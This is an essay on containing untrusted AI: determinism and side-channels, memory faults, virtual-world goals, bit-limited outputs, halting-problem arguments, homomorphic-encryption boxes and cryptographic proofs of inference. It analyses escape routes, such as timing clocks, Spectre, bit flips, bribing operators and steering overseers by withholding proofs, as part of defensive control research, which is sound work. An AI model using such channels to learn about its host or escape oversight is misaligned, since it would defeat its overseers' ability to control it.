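The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) made a similar argument about AI in a short forum post, *Side-channels* (2022). He begins by noting that someone outside a computer can spy on it using any physical means, such as a very accurate clock, a sensitive microphone or a magnetic sensor, while a program inside the computer has only its inputs.

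The argument can be put in four steps:

1. Let x be everything the program receives. If the program is deterministic, the contents of its memory after t steps are a function of x, say gₜ(x).
2. Any host that computes correctly must produce exactly gₜ(x). It makes no difference whether the host is a laptop or a data centre, or whether it runs at noon or at midnight.
3. The program can examine only its own memory.
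4. Its memory is the same on every correct host, so nothing in it can help the program tell one host from another.

Given x, the program's memory contains zero bits of information about the host. Dalrymple allows one exception, which is that the program can infer from having run this far that its host has at least a certain amount of computing power. He is unsure even about this, because the host might have found a shortcut for the computation.

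The input may still reveal a great deal. A prompt that contains today's date tells the program today's date. Dalrymple therefore attaches conditions to both the machine and the data:

- The program has no clock, no network access and no source of randomness.
- Work split among several processors gives the same result whichever processor finishes first. This has to hold on the GPUs as well as on the main processor, and for the traffic between them.
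- The memory corrects its own errors.
- The inputs would be just as likely in a universe quite unlike this one. His example is a universe in which octopus-like minds made of organosilicon built the AI and atoms follow different laws.

The condition on parallel work is the least obvious. A computer that stores numbers with 24 binary digits of precision rounds 99,999,999 to 100,000,000. If it adds 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then adds 1, it gets 1. If it first adds −100,000,000 and 1, it rounds the result to −100,000,000, and adding 100,000,000 then gives 0. When the order of addition depends on which processor finishes first, the program can use the sum as a crude clock. Fixing the order removes the clock but leaves some processors idle while they wait for others.

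Dalrymple thinks that a laboratory that cared could make its training deterministic without making it noticeably slower than current best practice. He says that ordinary sandboxing products do not provide full determinism, but he points to smart contracts as a working precedent. These are programs that many computers on a blockchain run separately, and all of the computers must reach the same result. Smart contracts are small programs that run on ordinary processors, so they are weak evidence about how much determinism would slow training across thousands of GPUs.

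### Three objections

One of three objections to the argument, from a commenter on the post, is that deterministic code can still reveal what kind of processor runs it. Suppose a function adds up a long list by giving an eighth of it to each of eight processor cores. The rounding errors in the total depend on that division, so a program can use them to work out the number of cores. Dalrymple answered that binary numbers, and even some details of how computers store fractions, are natural enough that an alien engineer might choose them too. The commenter replied that every such choice, including the sizes of the number's parts, the treatment of very small values and the existence of a "minus zero", reveals a few more bits of information. If five other choices reveal three bits each and minus zero reveals one, the total is 16 bits, enough to identify one design among 65,536.

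This objection is fair, but it doesn't contradict the argument. The rounding rule is part of the function, and the argument was never that the function is hidden from the program. Whether the rule reveals anything about the host depends on who chose it. If the operator lets the program use whatever arithmetic the chip provides, the −0.25 from AMD's chip is a fact about the host. If the operator specifies a rule and makes every host follow it, using an emulator where necessary, the program learns only what the operator chose.

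Dalrymple himself raises the second objection, which concerns data. Self-play in the board game Go satisfies his condition on inputs, since the rules of Go contain no information about biology or people. He suggests that a simulator of simple mechanics, filled with objects of random shapes, would carry somewhat more risk and be more useful for engineering. The large collections of web pages and videos that developers train on, he says, do not come close to meeting the condition.

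Dalrymple wanted an AI with no knowledge of virology or human psychology. This objection nearly rules that out for language models, because training on web text teaches them about both, and about how processors work. The argument still supports a narrower result about facts that are in neither the training data nor the prompt. For example, a deterministic model cannot work out which building it is in, what time it is, or whether another copy is running nearby. Those facts might matter to an operator who wants the model to behave the same in a test and in real use.

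The last objection is that real processors don't compute correctly. β-redex, in *All of β-redex's Comments + Replies*, brought up Spectre, a family of processor flaws that may let a program read data it shouldn't be able to see. Dalrymple replied that such attacks need a source of nondeterminism, such as a timer, and that without one they would be "robustly impossible". A further reply called this circular. If nothing nondeterministic reaches the program, no information about the outside does either, but someone has to show that a flawed processor never lets anything through. The same reply suggested that some hardware faults might depend on timing and so serve as a makeshift clock.

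The objection that the argument is circular is logically correct. The argument depends entirely on the word "correctly" in the second step, and no proof about functions can establish that a particular chip works correctly. The argument is still useful because it replaces an open-ended search for inward channels with the single question of whether the hardware ever gives a different result for the same program and input.

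### What a memory fault could reveal

One way to get a different result is a memory fault, such as a cosmic ray flipping a stored 0 to a 1. Dalrymple cites a range of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours and estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took one to three million device-hours. The expected number of faults for the whole run is then between

0.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ = 0.0002 and 20 × 10⁻⁹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 0.06.

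He concludes that a program inside the run would probably get no information this way. But GPT-3 is small by current standards. A run on 100,000 devices for 100 days takes 240 million device-hours, which would produce 0.05 to 4.8 faults at the same rates.

Even the larger figures are probably too low, because the calculation uses "device" in two senses. In studies of memory, a device is usually a single memory chip, while in a training run it is a whole processor with many such chips attached. *Feng Shui of Supercomputer Memory* (Sridharan, Stearley and colleagues) reports 18.8 to 73.6 faults per billion device-hours, depending on the manufacturer, in a supercomputer with 36 chips on each memory module. If each of the 100,000 processors had one such module, the run would have about 160 to 640 faults. GPU memory may be worse. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports one serious memory event per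 26,093 node-hours, or about 38,000 per billion node-hours, where a node is a computer that may hold several GPUs, on a cluster of NVIDIA's Ampere chips.

Most faults never reach the program. In *Understanding Memory Failures on a Petascale Arm System*, Ferreira, Levy and colleagues counted 4.37 million memory errors that the hardware of one supercomputer had detected and corrected. Errors in two bits at once are harder to correct, but *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* reports that they always ended the job on the Summit supercomputer, so the program did not continue with damaged data. The remaining errors are those the hardware fails to detect, which are by nature difficult to count.

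Suppose a bit flip does get through and the program notices it. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. The flip is equally likely whatever the truth about virology, so it provides no evidence on the subject. Recording the flip's position may take dozens of bits, but those bits describe only the flip.

The program has a better chance of inferring its altitude, because more cosmic-ray neutrons reach high places. Sridharan and colleagues put the neutron flux at Los Alamos (about 7,300 feet) at 4.39 times that at Oak Ridge (under 900 feet). Suppose a program knows these figures, thinks the two sites equally likely, and assumes that bit flips are rare and all caused by neutrons. After seeing one flip, it should give Los Alamos a probability of 4.39/5.39, or 81 per cent, which reduces its uncertainty by about a third of a bit.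 It can make this inference only if it already knows about both sites and about cosmic rays.

*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* builds on Dalrymple's post and argues that leftover errors teach a program nothing, because nobody can learn from completely random data. It puts the chance of an AI learning virology from them at zero. The altitude example shows that this is slightly too strong as a general rule. Real faults are not completely random, since their rate also varies with the manufacturer and some occur only when the hardware is hot. It is safe to say that accidental faults teach a program almost nothing, but a person with access to the machine could cause faults on purpose to send a message.

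A fault can do harm without giving the program any information. Dalrymple's worst case is a flipped sign in whatever part of an AI represents its goals, which would make it pursue the opposite of its previous goals. He recommends strong error correction mainly because of such cases.

### Agents that care only about a virtual world

The arguments so far concern limits on what a program can find out. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has proposed many schemes for controlling AI, wanted to limit its goals instead. In *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* (2015), he imagines an extremely detailed model of a sealed room that contains a cancer patient, medical equipment and a month's supplies. The AI sends commands to the equipment in the model. Its goal refers only to what happens in the model, such as the patient being alive and free of cancer.

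Armstrong expects the first attempts to go wrong. The AI might kill the patient by exploiting a loophole in the definition of "alive". The researchers would tighten the definition and run the AI again. Once it produced something that looked like a real cure, they would study the method and adapt it for use outside. The AI has no reason to trick the people reading its output, because they are not in the room and its goal doesn't involve them.

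The idea can be stated as a formula. Let W(a) be the history of the virtual world after a sequence of commands a, and let U score that history. The AI is supposed to output

a* = the sequence a for which U(W(a)) is highest.

This expression does not refer to the host or its operators. If the AI bribed an operator to give it a faster computer, W(a) would not change for any a, so the bribe could not raise any sequence's score.

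One commenter worried that the AI might take over the real world to stop people from giving its virtual patients cancer. Another answered that this is why the goal should refer only to the model, and why the operators should reset the AI after each episode. The next objection was that the AI still has a motive to act on reality as long as reality can affect the model. For example, an AI whose only goal is to win an online game could benefit from harassing its opponents in real life. Another commenter compared the AI to a program that searches for the shortest path through a maze, which takes the maze as given and represents nothing outside it. A critic replied that an AI that cannot correct its picture of the world isn't a very good AI. Others thought that such an AI could still invent drugs and tools, as long as the model's physics allowed them.

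The two sides are partly talking about different things. The formula defines a mathematical function, and a machine that computes it exactly will never prefer a bribe. But a real machine searching for a* has limited time and must choose what to compute next. If developers write the search themselves, they can inspect it and may be able to prove that it considers only sequences of commands in the room. If they instead train a neural network to produce high scores, training would reward it for raising its score by influencing the real computer, unless the container made that impossible. Armstrong's agents therefore need the container as much as any others do.

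They also need a very good model. Armstrong says the room would require a simulation of at least a whole human brain, and he considers what to do with a worse model an unsolved question. The proposal disturbed several commenters, because a simulation that detailed might be conscious, and the AI would be experimenting on it. Even an answer that is perfect within the model could be dangerous to copy in the real world. In a later post, Armstrong described an AI that designs a flu vaccine that works but, a few years later, kills everyone who took it.

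### Counting the permitted outputs

Isolation cannot make the vaccine safe, because the vaccine would leave the container as a permitted output. Mathematics can at least limit how much the program outputs.

An answer of k bits can take at most 2ᵏ forms, because each bit doubles the number of possibilities. One yes/no answer allows two messages, and twenty such answers allow 1,048,576. A 500-token answer from a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contains about 7,800 bits, so the number of possible messages has more than 2,300 digits.

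The bound holds only if the operator counts everything an outside observer can see. Suppose a program gives a single yes or no, but can do so in any second of an hour or not at all. It can then send any of 2 × 3,600 + 1 = 7,201 possible messages, or nearly 13 bits. To limit the output to one bit, the operator must release the answer at a fixed time and treat silence as a "no".

A program that can send only a few messages can still cause harm. If the operator asks whether to open a valve, a wrong answer may be disastrous. But when k is small, the operator can work through every possible answer in advance and decide whether each would be acceptable even if the program chose it maliciously. This is feasible for a one-bit answer but not for one of 7,800 bits.

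Requiring a machine-checked proof restricts the AI further. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a setup in which people write a mathematical statement and the AI tries to prove it. A simple program called a checker tests each step of the proof, releases one bit (1 if the proof is valid, 0 if not), and discards the proof. The AI could lie in an ordinary yes/no answer, but it cannot obtain a 1 for a false statement, so it can only choose whether to supply a proof when one exists.

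An AI that withholds some proofs can still steer people towards other questions, and so towards a plan that suits it. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. As a partial remedy, people could decide in advance which question to ask after each possible result, or run several AIs and look for suspicious failures. Answering late gives an AI the same opportunity as withholding a proof, and a fixed deadline deals with late answers.

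People can also get a long answer by asking many questions. Suppose they want a design that meets a formal specification. They first establish the length of the shortest such design. Then they ask whether any valid design of that length begins with 0, and after each reply they ask about the next bit. A design of 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 such questions instead of a search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. If they always take 0 when both bits are possible, only one design can result, so the AI cannot influence its content, though it can still stop cooperating at any point.

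A "yes" in this procedure is easy to confirm because the AI can show the checker a design. A "no" claims that no such design exists, and ordinary proofs of that may be far too long. The post suggests interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power asks the AI a series of questions that depend on secret random numbers. Such a checker can provably verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it would take. An AI that cheats would be caught with high probability. Nobody knows how much extra computation the AI would need.

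What a proof establishes depends on the proof checker and on the formal statement being proved. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post about the widely used proof checker Lean, warns that checkers can accept invalid proofs and that a formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Running several independently written checkers helps with the first problem but not the second. Many useful claims, such as "this vaccine is safe", also have no formal statement, unlike simple mathematical claims such as "this number has a factor below a thousand".

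### Does a theorem rule out containment?

A well-known paper, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), argues that total containment of a superintelligent AI is impossible in principle. Its proof relies on Turing's result that no general method can predict whether a program will ever stop (the halting problem).

Turing's result can be proved by contradiction. Suppose that a program Halt(P, I) always correctly determines whether a program P stops on input I. We can then write a program Q that takes the text of a program P and runs Halt(P, P). If the answer is "stops", Q runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", Q stops. If we run Q on its own text, it stops exactly when Halt(Q, Q) returns "runs for ever". Halt is therefore wrong about Q, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

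Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

1. Suppose that a procedure Harm(R, D) correctly decides, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if T stops, runs a routine that certainly harms someone.
3. Running T harms nobody by itself. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T stops on I.
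4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops. T and I could be anything, so Harm solves the halting problem, which is impossible.

This kind of argument, called a reduction, shows that anyone who could solve the new problem could also solve one already known to be unsolvable. The proof is valid, and it rules out any single procedure that correctly classifies every possible program as harmful or harmless.

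The third step assumes that T is harmless to run, even though T is an arbitrary program. The paper's reason is that "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". The proof that containment is impossible therefore assumes that an isolated machine can safely run any program. This is not a contradiction, because the paper defines containment in an unusual way. An AI is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to expect harm and lets it act otherwise, which requires a judgment about each program. Noninterference requires no such judgment, because the three conditions of the unwinding theorem concern only the machine, whatever program it runs.

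Alfonseca and colleagues point out that complete isolation also blocks any useful output. Once the operator lets an answer out, somebody has to judge it, but judging one finite answer is a different task from predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

The theorem doesn't apply to programs with bounded memory either. A deterministic machine with n bits of memory, counting everything it can change, has 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs for 2ⁿ steps without stopping, it must have been in some state twice, so it will repeat itself and never stop. An observer can therefore always find out whether it stops by running it for 2ⁿ steps. That is 256 steps for 8 bits but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 bits, which is too many to run, so this exception has little practical value by itself. Even small programs can be very hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with only five states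 that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

A limit on running time is more useful. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, and its operator can cap the number of tokens, so it always stops. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building AI only from designs that are guaranteed to stop. An operator could then run the program in isolation on a given input and examine the result, assuming that someone had defined "harm" precisely enough for a computer to check. This checks only one input at a time. If inputs can be any length, no general procedure can decide, for every program that always stops, whether it will ever give a bad answer. If their length is limited, the number of inputs is finite but usually enormous.

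*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a broader conclusion through Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. It also notes that properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, fall outside the theorem and remain decidable. Such properties include whether a program contains any instruction that opens a network connection and whether a list of simulated gates refers to memory outside the simulation.

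Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those used for train scheduling. They doubt this could work for a superintelligent AI, which they assume can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. That is a reasonable practical worry, but their theorem does not establish it. They also conclude that any check for harm must have at least a small error rate. This is true of a procedure that must classify every program as harmful or harmless. A procedure that can leave cases undecided will never approve a harmful program if it approves only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. It will also turn away harmless programs that nobody has proved safe, and at present it would turn away every large language model.

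## Encrypting a computation and proving it was done

A host that simulates a machine can read everything inside it, and the simulation's guarantee fails if the host miscalculates. Homomorphic encryption avoids both problems because it lets a computer calculate on data it cannot read. Related techniques let the owner of a computer prove which calculation it ran.

Ordinary encryption can neither hide a computation from the machine running it nor prove that the computation was done. As Hayes (2012) explains, it protects a message in transit but hides nothing from the recipient, who has the key. Homomorphic encryption is for cases where the recipient has to compute on the data but isn't trusted to see it.

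### Adding two numbers without reading them

Most ciphers scramble numbers so thoroughly that arithmetic on the scrambled versions is meaningless. *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* gives the example of AES, a standard cipher. If you encrypt a number with AES, double the result and decrypt it, you get gibberish, whereas a homomorphic cipher gives you twice the original number.

Here is a toy version that works on single digits, with 997 as the secret key. To encrypt a digit m, the key-holder picks two random whole numbers, a large q and a small e, and calculates

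c = 997 × q + 10 × e + m

To decrypt c, the key-holder divides it by 997 and takes the last digit of the remainder. The 10 × e term is called noise. Without it, every encryption of 0 would be a multiple of 997, and anyone with a few of them could work out the key.

The key-holder encrypts 3 (with q = 52 and e = 2) and 4 (with q = 37 and e = 1):

997 × 52 + 20 + 3 = 51,867

997 × 37 + 10 + 4 = 36,903

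The host adds these and gets 88,770, which it cannot decrypt. The key-holder divides 88,770 by 997, finds a remainder of 37, and reads off the last digit, 7.

Multiplication also works. The product of the two encrypted numbers is 1,914,047,901, which leaves a remainder of 322. Its last digit is 2, which matches the last digit of 3 × 4 = 12.

Anyone could guess a three-digit key, so real schemes use far larger numbers and more complicated mathematics. A cipher that allows both addition and multiplication without limit can run any program, because those two operations on single bits are enough to build every logic circuit. According to *A very casual introduction to Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2012), researchers in the 1980s and 1990s found quite a few ciphers that allowed one of the two operations, but none that allowed both without serious limitations.

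### Noise and bootstrapping

The toy cipher fails at the next multiplication. The two inputs had remainders of 23 and 14, which gave 37 when added but 322 when multiplied. If the host multiplies the product by the encrypted 3 again, the remainder should be 322 × 23 = 7,406. That is more than 997, so the noise overflows and the division leaves 427 instead. The key-holder then reads 7 rather than the correct last digit, 6 (3 × 4 × 3 = 36).

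A larger key only postpones this. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry found a way to remove the noise, called bootstrapping. It relies on the fact that decryption is itself a calculation, so a homomorphic cipher can carry it out on encrypted data:

1. The key-holder encrypts the secret key and gives the encrypted version to the host.
2. When an encrypted number becomes too noisy, the host runs the decryption procedure on it, using the encrypted key.
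3. The host never has the key in readable form, so the result also comes out encrypted. It is a fresh encryption of the same number.
4. Decryption strips out the old noise. The only noise in the fresh version comes from the steps of the decryption procedure.

This works if the cipher can tolerate the noise from its own decryption plus at least one more operation. The host can then alternate between calculating and refreshing indefinitely. Gentry (2010), in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, calls this scheme "fully homomorphic" because the host can compute any function of the data without the key. Its security rests on the unproven assumption that a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

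### Christiano's cryptographic box

Soon afterwards, Paul Christiano, who later became well known for his research on AI alignment, proposed using Gentry's discovery as a container. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010), the developers have an AI that is clever enough to be useful but that they cannot trust at all. They worry even about what it could do with the heat and radio waves from its processor. The scheme goes like this:

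1. The operator creates a public key, which is enough for encrypting and calculating, and a secret key for decrypting. The secret key stays away from the host.
2. The operator encrypts the AI's code and all the data it will need.
3. The host runs the encrypted code for a fixed time. The AI leaves an encrypted message.
4. The operator destroys the AI. The host then runs a checking program on the message, also under encryption, which produces a single encrypted bit.
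5. The key-holder decrypts that bit. If it is a "no", nobody decrypts anything else.

In the original version, the message was the code for a second AI, and the checker tested whether that AI was provably friendly to humans. Christiano later added that the box would work for any problem whose answer a program can verify.

Some commenters doubted that the host could run a program without knowing what it was. One cited a theorem by Barak and colleagues that no general method can disguise a program and leave it usable. Christiano answered that code is data for an interpreter, and the interpreter can be public. The theorem is about disguised programs whose output anyone can read, but here the output stays encrypted.

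The box's guarantee follows by reduction from the security of its cipher. Suppose the AI had a detectable effect on the host, such as a pattern in the host's power use, that a harmless program of the same length would not have. An observer could then tell an encryption of the AI from an encryption of the harmless program without the key. If the cipher is secure, no feasible calculation can do that, so the AI has no such effect.

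A commenter raised timing attacks and the Spectre flaws, and suggested that the AI might send signals by pausing. A reply, written as the post's author, explained that an encrypted program has no way to pause, because the host performs the same operations whatever the encrypted data mean. The host can be badly flawed, or even hostile, without weakening the guarantee. Only the machine that holds the secret key must not leak.

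### The key, the output and the view inside

Whoever has the secret key can read the AI's memory and every message it produced, including the ones that failed the check. One commenter predicted that people would decrypt a rejected answer to see what it said. Christiano hoped that cryptographers could design a limited key that decrypts only approved outputs, so that the operator could destroy the full one. He was confident that this was possible but admitted that the existing system didn't include it. *FHE can't save us* (2024), a forum post on the drawbacks of the idea, adds the political problem that the people with the key would decide whether and when to release a very powerful AI. It suggests splitting the key among several institutions so that a minimum number of them must agree to use it.

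As with a simulation, an approved output can still do harm, so the operator also needs to limit the output's length or require machine-checked proofs. The follow-up post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* treats this as a separate question by imagining a hostile genie whose owner can design a filter for every message it sends.

The first commenter thought the original plan would fail at this point. Proving that a mind built by a hostile superintelligence is friendly would take much stronger methods than building a friendly one, so people who could prove it would very probably have built a friendly mind already. Christiano disagreed about how hard the checking would be but agreed that the difficulty lay there: "The weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine."

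The encryption prevents both the host and the overseers from reading the AI. If the decrypted bit is a "no", the developers don't know whether the AI failed, refused or ran out of time. As Christiano writes, "You can't even tell if the AI just gave up". Babcock and colleagues wanted a container to have faithful logs and reliable tripwires, and the encrypted box has neither. The host could run a tripwire under encryption, but someone would have to decrypt the alarm, which gives the AI another bit to influence. The box therefore seems a poor place to study an AI. It makes more sense for an AI whose answers are easy to check and whose workings nobody needs to see.

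The same reply about pausing ends by saying that the cryptography still looks fine, but that Christiano no longer endorses the idea or finds it interesting.

### Splitting the computation among several machines

*A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) objects that the box depends on an unproved assumption about lattices. It instead proposes secure multi-party computation, a technique from the 1980s in which several parties calculate together on data that none of them can read.

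To split the number 5 into shares, the operator picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x. Alice gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 8. Bob gets 11, the height at x = 2, and Charlie gets 14, the height at x = 3. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find its height at x = 0, which is 5. In the real scheme, which uses a finite set of numbers, one share alone reveals nothing about the original number, however much computing power its owner has.

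Suppose the operator also shares the number 2, using a slope of 4. The new shares are 6, 10 and 14. Each party adds its own two shares, giving 14, 21 and 28. These lie on the line y = 7 + 7x, which starts at 7, the sum of the two secrets. The parties can also multiply secrets, but they have to exchange messages to do it.

This replaces a mathematical assumption with the assumption that people won't collude, because any two of the three can pool their shares and read everything. The guarantee also covers each machine separately, not all three together. In the post's demonstration, a large pattern in the Game of Life ran about three times slower with the protocol than without it. *FHE can't save us* estimates that multi-party computation makes things roughly a hundred times slower, but that is on top of the slowdown from homomorphic encryption, which the newer post doesn't use. A neural network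 would need an enormous number of multiplications, and therefore of messages, so a test on a grid of cells is weak evidence of how much the protocol would slow an AI.

### Encryption compared with simulation

The natural alternative to an encrypted program is a simulation of logic gates, the most practical of the deeper simulations.

| | Gate simulation | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|
| What the host can read | Everything | The program's length and running time |
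| What must work correctly | The host's processor, memory and software | The machine that holds the secret key |
| Main assumption | The host never miscalculates in a way that helps the program | Nobody can solve the mathematical problem behind the cipher |
| What overseers can watch | The whole computation | Only what the key-holder decrypts |
| Slowdown | About 2,000 times, on the round figures used earlier | Roughly 10,000 times or more, with only the prompt encrypted |

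Encryption gives a stronger guarantee against outward channels than simulation does. An operator who doubts the host's hardware, or doesn't own it, has good reason to prefer encryption. But an operator who trusts the hardware and wants to know how the AI behaves will learn more from a simulation, and probably faster.

### What encrypted AI costs

In 2010 Christiano guessed that a program would run "only a couple billion times slower" under the best cryptography of the day, even with dedicated hardware. Part of the slowdown comes from memory, because a host that doesn't know which location a program is accessing must process all of them. One commenter calculated that a program with 500 megabytes of memory would therefore run at least 500 million times slower. The same commenter pointed out that neural networks largely avoid this problem because they use all their connections anyway, in an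 order that doesn't depend on the data.

Modern systems also save time by packing many numbers into one encrypted block. Most systems for language models use CKKS, an encryption scheme that works with approximate values. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, uses settings that let each block hold 32,768 numbers.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running Llama 3 8B, Meta's eight-billion-weight language model, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. The run took 366.4 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The paper also lists an earlier system that ran the slightly smaller Llama 2 7B in 85 seconds on eight consumer GPUs, with only the last 128 of 4,096 tokens encrypted.

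*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that automatically spreads encrypted computation over several GPUs. With it, Llama 3 8B processed 128 encrypted tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100, 25.3 seconds on eight H100s, and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation GPUs. BERT-Base, a much smaller language model from 2018, took 15 seconds on one H100.

These times cover reading the prompt, not writing an answer. If every new token took another 94.5 seconds, a 500-token answer would take about 13 hours. The actual time would probably be shorter, since processing a single token involves less arithmetic than processing a whole prompt.

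Neither paper gives the time for an ordinary run of Llama 3 8B, but it can be estimated. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 16 gigabytes, and an H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes at least 5 milliseconds. If the whole prompt takes 10 milliseconds, encryption slows the model by a factor of about 9,000 in the faster system and 37,000 in the slower one.

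*FHE can't save us* puts the slowdown between 1,000 and 1,000,000, which fits, but some of its supporting figures are misleading. It reports that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about 9 seconds. Llama 3 8B needs around 10¹² multiplications to read 128 tokens, which would take about 290,000 years at that rate. The post also gives a formula in which the computation required doubles with each successive step, but bootstrapping prevents this growth. If the formula held, no computer could run the system by Fan and colleagues, whose non-linear functions alone have a total depth of 1,290 successive multiplications.

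The post's main claim is about training, where it looks much stronger. With a 10,000-fold slowdown, a training run that normally takes 100 days would take about 2,700 years on the same hardware.

Homomorphic encryption also reduces accuracy. It offers only addition and multiplication, so engineers must replace functions such as square roots and exponentials with polynomials that approximate them. Fan and colleagues tested the effect on eight short samples of text. Using polynomials without encryption raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79. Their paper has a placeholder instead of a perplexity figure for the encrypted model. The only result it gives for that model is from one small test, in which all three runs produced the expected next token.

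All of these systems protect a customer's prompt from a cloud company, which can still read the model's weights. Christiano's box would encrypt the weights too. With the settings in *Cachemir*, an encrypted block consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients of 1,763 bits each, or about 7,000 bits for every number it holds. By this rough estimate, eight billion weights would take up to 7 terabytes of memory instead of 16 gigabytes. Multiplying two encrypted numbers also takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

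However, containment might not need encrypted weights. If only the prompt and everything the model computes from it are encrypted, the host's behaviour can depend on the weights but cannot detectably depend on the prompt, so the AI could not use the hardware to react to anything it had read. This is weaker than Christiano's guarantee, but systems that exist today could provide it.

### Proving that a model produced an output

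Encryption helps an operator who doesn't trust the AI. Outsiders who don't trust the operator need evidence that the computation was done, and the operator may refuse to show them the weights. They could ask for part of the computation to be rerun elsewhere, or they could use cryptographic methods that don't require an auditor to repeat any of it.

Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose an operator multiplies two tables of numbers, A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims that the product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The auditor picks a random pair of numbers, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies each table by it:

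B × r = (17, 23), and A × (17, 23) = (63, 143)

C × r = (63, 143)

The results match. If the operator had put 51 in place of 50, the last number would have been 145. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion small multiplications, while this check takes 50 million. A false product can pass only if the auditor picks an unlucky r. If the auditor picks each entry of r at random from a billion possible values, the chance of that is at most one in a billion.

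A proof of a whole model run extends this idea and hides the tables:

1. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that works like a sealed envelope. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the operator can't change them afterwards without the change being detectable.
2. The operator runs the model on an input and records the intermediate values.
3. Software turns the run into a long list of equations that these values satisfy only if every step was correct.
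4. The operator commits to the values and then answers random challenges about the equations. To avoid a long exchange of messages, the software usually derives the challenges from the commitments themselves.
5. The auditor checks the answers against the input, the output and the commitment to the weights.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) lists four properties that a proof of training should have. An honest operator should always be able to produce a proof that the auditor accepts. The proof should be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. It should be succinct, so that its size and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation. It should also be sound, meaning that an operator has almost no chance of proving a false claim without breaking the underlying cryptography.

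The auditor has to trust only the mathematics and the checking software, not the operator's hardware. The equations also fix the rounding rule, so an operator whose chip returned −0.25 where the rule gives 0.0 would have to redo the calculation using that rule before proving it.

### What a proof says about safety

An operator proves only that the model behind a particular commitment produces a particular output from a particular input, so the proof can be valid even if the model is dangerous.

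Such proofs could still support a safety rule. A regulator might test a model, record its commitment, and later demand proofs that a company's answers came from the tested model and not from a cheaper or less careful one. But the proofs don't rule out other computations, so the company could also be running another model. For the same reason, they can't show that no forbidden training run took place, which is what many treaties would require.

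Operators can sometimes prove a property of the model itself. *Certified but Private* (2026) covers proofs that a hidden network meets a stated guarantee, using a method that calculates limits on the network's outputs. For a network with three layers of 20 artificial neurons that recognises handwritten digits, one proof took 45 seconds. Table lookups took 43.6 seconds of that, while proving the matrix multiplications took 0.35 seconds. The guarantee has to be a precise mathematical statement, and nobody has one for "this language model is safe".

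### What proofs cost

Figures for proofs of inference vary widely. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test of zkLLM, an earlier system, on Llama 2 7B. *DiFR* (2025) gives costs for zkLLM on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and for a more general system on the 7-billion-weight version. For training, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes the zkDL system, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers training that adjusts only small add-on tables called adapters.

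| What the operator proves | Model | Time to prove | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| One token | Llama 2 7B | 2,646 seconds | *DiFR* |
| One run | Llama 2 13B | 803 seconds, plus 986 to commit | *DiFR* |
| One step of adapter training | Language model with small adapters | 16.8 seconds | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* |
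| One step of full training | 10 million weights | Tens of seconds | *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* |

An ordinary run of a 7-billion-weight model takes roughly 10 milliseconds for a single token to 100 milliseconds for a long text. Producing the proof takes 388 seconds, which by that estimate is about 4,000 to 40,000 times longer, a slowdown similar to that of encryption. The auditor can check the 183-kilobyte proof in 2.36 seconds.

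*DiFR* repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from the larger Llama would take 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving. The estimate is probably too high. An operator needs to commit to a fixed set of weights only once, which removes nearly all of the 23 days. The 18-day figure is based on a separate proof for each token, but running the model once over the finished text computes its prediction at every position, so one longer proof might cover the whole answer.

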